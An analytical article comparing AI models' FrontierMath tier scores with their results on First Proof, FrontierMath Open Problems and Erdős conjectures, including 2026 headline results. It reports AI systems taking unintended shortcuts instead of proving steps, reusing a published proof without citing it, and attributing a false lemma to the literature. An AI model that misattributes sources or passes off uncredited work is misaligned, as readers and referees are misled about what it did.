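The published comments cover too few solutions to establish how often models use shortcuts. By March 2026, models had solved 20 of the private Tier 4 problems, and the comments describe six of those solutions at least partly. Three of the six used an unintended shortcut: Pantone's two and the one with the preprint. Even if the other three used none, the share among all 20 could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, because nobody has publicly described the remaining 14.

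The six are not a random sample either. Epoch AI tends to ask for comments when a result is new, and a striking reaction is more interesting to publish than an indifferent one. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's similar complaint about AI and open problems, that "successes are announced and failures are not." The comments on solutions are subject to this bias, but FrontierMath's scores avoid it because they count every problem.

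Glazer said in early 2025, before GPT-5, that most Tier 3 solutions and many Tier 2 solutions came from heuristic shortcuts. His remark is the closest we have to a frequency for the base set. The pattern may have changed since then, because Pantone found GPT-6 Astra's solution to one of his later problems quite close to his own. But one author's experience with three problems is very weak evidence.

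Outside readers haven't filled the gap. The first public sample problem contained a definition that made it meaningless as written. Apparently nobody reported this for four months, until the LessWrong essay's author noticed it within five minutes. The problem's contributor replied that models had still tried sensible approaches, so they seemed to have understood what he meant.

GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 41 private Tier 4 problems correctly in a single run. Epoch AI could use that run to measure how often the model found the intended idea and how often it extrapolated instead of proving a step. It would have to ask every problem's author to assess the solution. The authors would still be judging the model's written explanation, which can leave out a guess it made along the way.

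## Results on research problems outside the tiers

If FrontierMath scores reflect an ability that transfers to research, models that score well should also do well on research mathematics in other formats. Every problem in Tiers 1–4 has an exact answer that its author already knew and that a program can check. Three projects from 2026 use problems that lack one or both of these features.

| | Answer a program can check | Full proof |
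|---|---|---|
| People had already solved it | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | First Proof |
| Nobody had solved it | FrontierMath: Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |

GPT-6 Astra has scores in three of the four cells: 97.6% on Tier 4, 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Terence Tao co-wrote, argues that benchmark scores and solutions to open problems are different achievements, not levels on a single scale. The same caution applies to these three scores, because the problem sets also differ in difficulty, in budget and in how the organizers chose the problems.

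### First Proof: unpublished lemmas and expert referees

First Proof tests whether AI systems can write complete proofs of results that mathematicians have proved in their own research but haven't yet published. Many of these results are lemmas, which are steps toward a larger theorem.

In First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, anyone could try ten problems for a week. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to present.

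For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been online, and a referee checked the proof. Contributors then tried their problems on several current models, including GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped two problems that were too close to published results. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

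The four systems in the test had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty referees met at Harvard to grade the anonymous solutions as they would journal submissions, with at least two referees per solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

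Contributors also recorded in advance how hard they thought their problems were. One expected a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student to need two or three weeks for his problem on von Neumann algebras. Two others thought an advanced graduate student in the field could solve their problem on matroids. These estimates are fairly close to those for Tier 4, so the two tests may differ more in format than in difficulty, though both sets of estimates come from people who already knew the solutions.

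For the third batch, in October, human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and a wrong proof could get a negative score. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. The table combines those results with the costs published in First Proof (2026) and the base models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

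| Batch | System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 | $3,186 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 5 | $117 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

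The June counts follow from First Proof's later statement that both systems had improved by two. At the time, Howlett gave ranges of six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for GPT-5.5 Pro, because some solutions were borderline.

GPT-6 Astra on its own cost about $5 per correct proof. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that combines Astra with other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved two more problems than Astra alone at 52 times the total cost. Another scaffold, MerLean, solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, even though it combined Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, the model with the perfect Tier 4 score.

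Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Unlike FrontierMath's grading, First Proof's negative scores favor withholding an uncertain answer. Siege's number of correct answers may therefore be low partly because it withheld answers that were uncertain.

None of these figures is precise, because there were only ten problems. Astra's success rate, with seven correct proofs, has a 95% Wilson interval of 40% to 89%. The improvement since June was also measured on different problems, although the October ones were probably not easier, since they allowed longer proofs.

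### What the referees objected to

A correct proof can still have faults that a FrontierMath score would not measure. One of the June problems, by Richard Schwartz, resembled a problem he had already solved in print. Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting his published proof, and two of them reused his labels for points without citing the paper. Referees noted that a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a submission from a person.

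On a problem about when a probability inequality holds, the scaffold from UCLA relied on a false lemma that it attributed to the literature. The referees constructed a counterexample and rejected the proof. More generally, Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems wrote out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

Some proofs were better than this suggests. One system solved a problem on stochastic differential equations differently from the contributors, and its approach impressed the referees.

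Citations have improved since June, when referees found missing or wrong references in eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten submissions. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing is still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

Humanize spent more than ProofCouncil but made major errors in every submission. It was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that reviewers considered generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Extra spending added two correct proofs to what Astra managed alone, but it couldn't make up for Humanize's much weaker model.

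### Open Problems: unsolved questions with checkable answers

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* is the closest of the three projects to the original benchmark. A solution must still be an object that a program can check, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, but the problems are unsolved when Epoch AI accepts them. Five hundred mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities in May 2026 to write problems for the set, according to He, who informally calls it "Tier 5".

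One of the solved problems shows why the format works. Every polynomial has a Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its roots. Mathematicians had long tried and failed to find a polynomial whose group is $M_{23}$, an exceptional finite group. Finding one was very hard, but a computer can work out the group of any candidate.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives one aim of the project as providing a "denominator" for AI's contributions, since a list of successes doesn't show how many other problems the models failed to solve. Proposers and referees also grade each problem in advance by how significant a solution would be. He gives the results as of autumn 2026:

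| Significance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 10 |

Of the ten solutions, AI systems produced five without human collaborators, and people working with AI produced the other five. Both solutions in the top two categories were joint work. One is a counterexample about committee elections, and the other concerns a method for proving numbers irrational. AI alone solved 5 of the 40 problems in the lower two categories and none of the nine in the upper two. With such small numbers, this isn't evidence that more significant problems are harder for AI. If the five solutions were spread at random over the 49 problems, the chance that none would be in the top two categories is about one in three.

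Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. If so, between 29 and 44 of the 49 problems are solvable, and AI alone has solved 11–17% of those. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

These counts can't be compared directly with one model's Tier 4 score, because anyone can work on the problems with any model for as long as they like. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution by prompting GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then solved the same problem in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Several models could therefore solve the problem at least some of the time, once someone had found that a model could do it.

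### FrontierMath Erdős: open conjectures and formal proofs

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies began announcing solutions to them in 2025. Many of those problems were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them, had criticized their use as a benchmark for this reason. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He considered each difficult and important enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal.

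A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and works without internet access or human guidance. It has a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Epoch AI didn't know Astra's prices when it ran the test, so attempts could exceed the cost limit and reach about $550. In that run, Astra also settled a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because its $405 cost was over the limit.

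Astra solved two problems that the other four models all failed. The gap is small, but it is probably not due to luck, at least on these two problems, because Astra kept solving them when Epoch AI later gave it more attempts. It solved one in all six of its attempts and the other in all four.

With larger budgets and other variations, Astra settled three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI completed between two and five attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

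One of the five solutions answered a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem." Take $n$ positive whole numbers such that no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property: the subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each total from 0 to 15 exactly once. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, $N$, can never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best known examples had reached $0.22002\cdot 2^n$. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a set with

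$$N\le \varepsilon\,2^n.$$

It built these sets from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink toward zero. The proof was correct but not easy to understand until Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

On September 1, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described AI breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon." By October 29, 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures had been solved, according to the benchmark page accompanying Adamczewski and Bloom. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs on October 6. At least five of the 17 are conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in two or more attempts. Epoch AI plans to exclude solved conjectures from comparisons when a model's training data is recent enough to include the solutions.

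An earlier study found a similar success rate on a less selective list of problems. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that an AI agent settled 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 9% of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four Erdős problems as unambiguously resolved, because several of the nine statements were parts or variants of a problem.

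### Why GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on one test and 3% on another

The table compares the models that took more than one of these tests. The scores for Tier 4 are on v2.

| Model | Tier 4 | First Proof, October | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 7 of 10 | 2 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | 3 of 10, with Siege | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | – | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | – | 0 of 68 |
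| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | – | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | – | 0 of 68 |

The main reason for the gap between Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős is probably how the organizers selected the problems. A problem can enter Tier 4 only if its author has solved it, while Bloom looked for problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve, often for decades. No person had solved any of the 68 when he made the list. A mathematician who could do every Tier 4 problem in their own field might well solve none of them. A score of 3% is therefore weak evidence against transfer, because the standard is much higher than Tier 4's.

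The lack of a known answer also makes the work harder. On an open conjecture, a model must choose whether to look for a proof or a counterexample without being told whether the conjecture is true. Two of Astra's five solutions went against what Erdős had expected. A wrong choice can waste the whole attempt, as it did when a Princeton system tried to disprove a true statement in First Proof's June batch.

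First Proof is the better test of how asking for a proof instead of a number affects results, because its problems, like those in the tiers, have known solutions. Astra missed one of 41 problems on Tier 4 and three of ten on First Proof. If it had been equally likely to fail any problem in either set, three or more of its four failures would have been in First Proof only about 2% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. The cause could still be harder problems rather than the demand for a proof. First Proof's referees could test this by grading full proofs that Astra writes for Tier 4 problems.

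Requiring a proof in Lean also adds work. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive an advanced result that the Lean library didn't yet contain. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model could find a good argument and still score zero because it ran out of money while formalizing it.

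A small budget probably explains part of Astra's drop on First Proof, where it spent less than $4 per problem. ProofCouncil spent almost $190 per problem and solved nine of ten, which is statistically compatible with Astra's Tier 4 score. A small budget doesn't explain the drop on the Erdős problems in the same way, because Astra had more to spend on each of them than on a Tier 4 problem. Spending eleven times as much in total raised the number it solved only from two to five.

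These comparisons also bear on He's claim that AI can solve the generic research problem nine times out of ten if it is well defined. The Erdős conjectures meet that condition, since each has an exact statement in Lean, but Astra solved only 3% of them. He's figure is more reasonable for results that a graduate student might prove in a few weeks. It matches ProofCouncil's score, though that score required a scaffold, and referees would still have asked for changes to the citations and the writing.

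### The major results of autumn 2026

On October 26, almost three weeks after its mass release of proofs, OpenAI published further results, including two that mathematicians and computer scientists outside AI would recognize as major. One was its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for $n$ variables satisfies a given list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic described its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input.

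OpenAI also announced a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus, and its proof settles two other central conjectures in analysis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, reports that their Lean proof passed its checks in under 48 hours.

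No amount of familiarity with questions that have one exact answer is enough to produce these proofs. They show that AI systems can do research of the highest importance. They don't show how often the systems succeed when somebody gives them such a problem. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, before these results came out, Tao listed four weaknesses in evidence of this kind, and Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth:

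- Companies announce successes and don't disclose failures.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost.
- Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the system.
- A solution may already be partly or wholly in the literature.
- Nobody compares different models on the same problems.

The most serious gap is that the number of failures is unknown. OpenAI's October 6 release addressed 372 problems, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many OpenAI tried. Bloom's list of 68 conjectures provides a rough limit, because he fixed it before the release. Since August, 17 of them have been resolved, so if OpenAI tried all 68, its systems' success rate was at most 25%.

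Reported costs can also leave out failed attempts. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten had worked, the cost per solution, including failures, would have been up to $20,000.

Anthropic reported no human guidance for the core of its 3-SAT algorithm, but the Riemann proof was joint work with a mathematician. That mathematician thinks nearly all the big results of the summer were prompted by serious mathematicians who knew what to ask.

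Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same article recalls that in October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had actually found solutions already in print. That can't have happened with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the proof of local smoothing, since no earlier solution existed, but both may still combine known techniques. As of July 2026, Epoch AI thought that even the most impressive AI results did so.

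After the August announcement, people tried the same ten problems on publicly available models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports Alpöge's statement that Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a report that both Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces.

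Yet Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on Bloom's 68 problems. OpenAI's ten problems were a favorable selection because OpenAI had already shown that an AI could solve them, whereas Bloom chose his without knowing which ones an AI could solve. The same model can therefore solve half of one list of important open problems and none of another. People who judge models only by announced results see only favorable selections like OpenAI's.

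### Did the tier scores predict any of this?

The timing is consistent with gains on the tiers transferring to research problems. GPT-5.4 Pro set a Tier 4 record in early 2026 and produced the first solution on Open Problems. GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly all of Tier 4 and was the first model to solve anything on FrontierMath Erdős. On First Proof, OpenAI's models improved from five correct proofs to seven between June and October. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of that increase may come from changing disclosure habits.

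But scores on nearly all benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. An underlying general ability may be improving, or companies may work on each area separately and improve them all for every release. In the second case, a model would get better at FrontierMath problems and at proofs in the same month without either skill helping the other. The results on First Proof and the Erdős problems can't rule this out, because developers also train their models on proofs.

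The tier scores were a poor guide to when major results would arrive. When OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on May 20, 2026, the best published Tier 4 score for a single model was 40%. GPT-5.4, which has been credited with the disproof, had solved only 13 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's single run. Errors in v1 made both figures too low, but a conjecture that had been open for 80 years was still disproved before models could reliably solve the problems written for FrontierMath.

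That order makes sense because a discovery takes only one successful attempt, and a company can choose among hundreds of open problems and try many times. A benchmark score is an average over problems that somebody else chose. A model that solves one important problem in a hundred has a low average but may still change a field.

The tiers don't help much in comparing the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 is only about one problem behind GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, but Siege, which uses Opus 5.5, solved four fewer First Proof problems than Astra did. Differences in caution and settings may explain that gap, but Tier 4 scores don't predict it. The internal models behind some of the autumn's largest results can't be included in the comparison because their developers haven't published tier scores for them.

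Neither the tiers nor any of the three newer tests measures the ability to find a good question. First Proof's organizers consider this ability at least as important as proving the answer, but have no concrete proposal for testing it. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the four organizers, told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and that one of them was really good.
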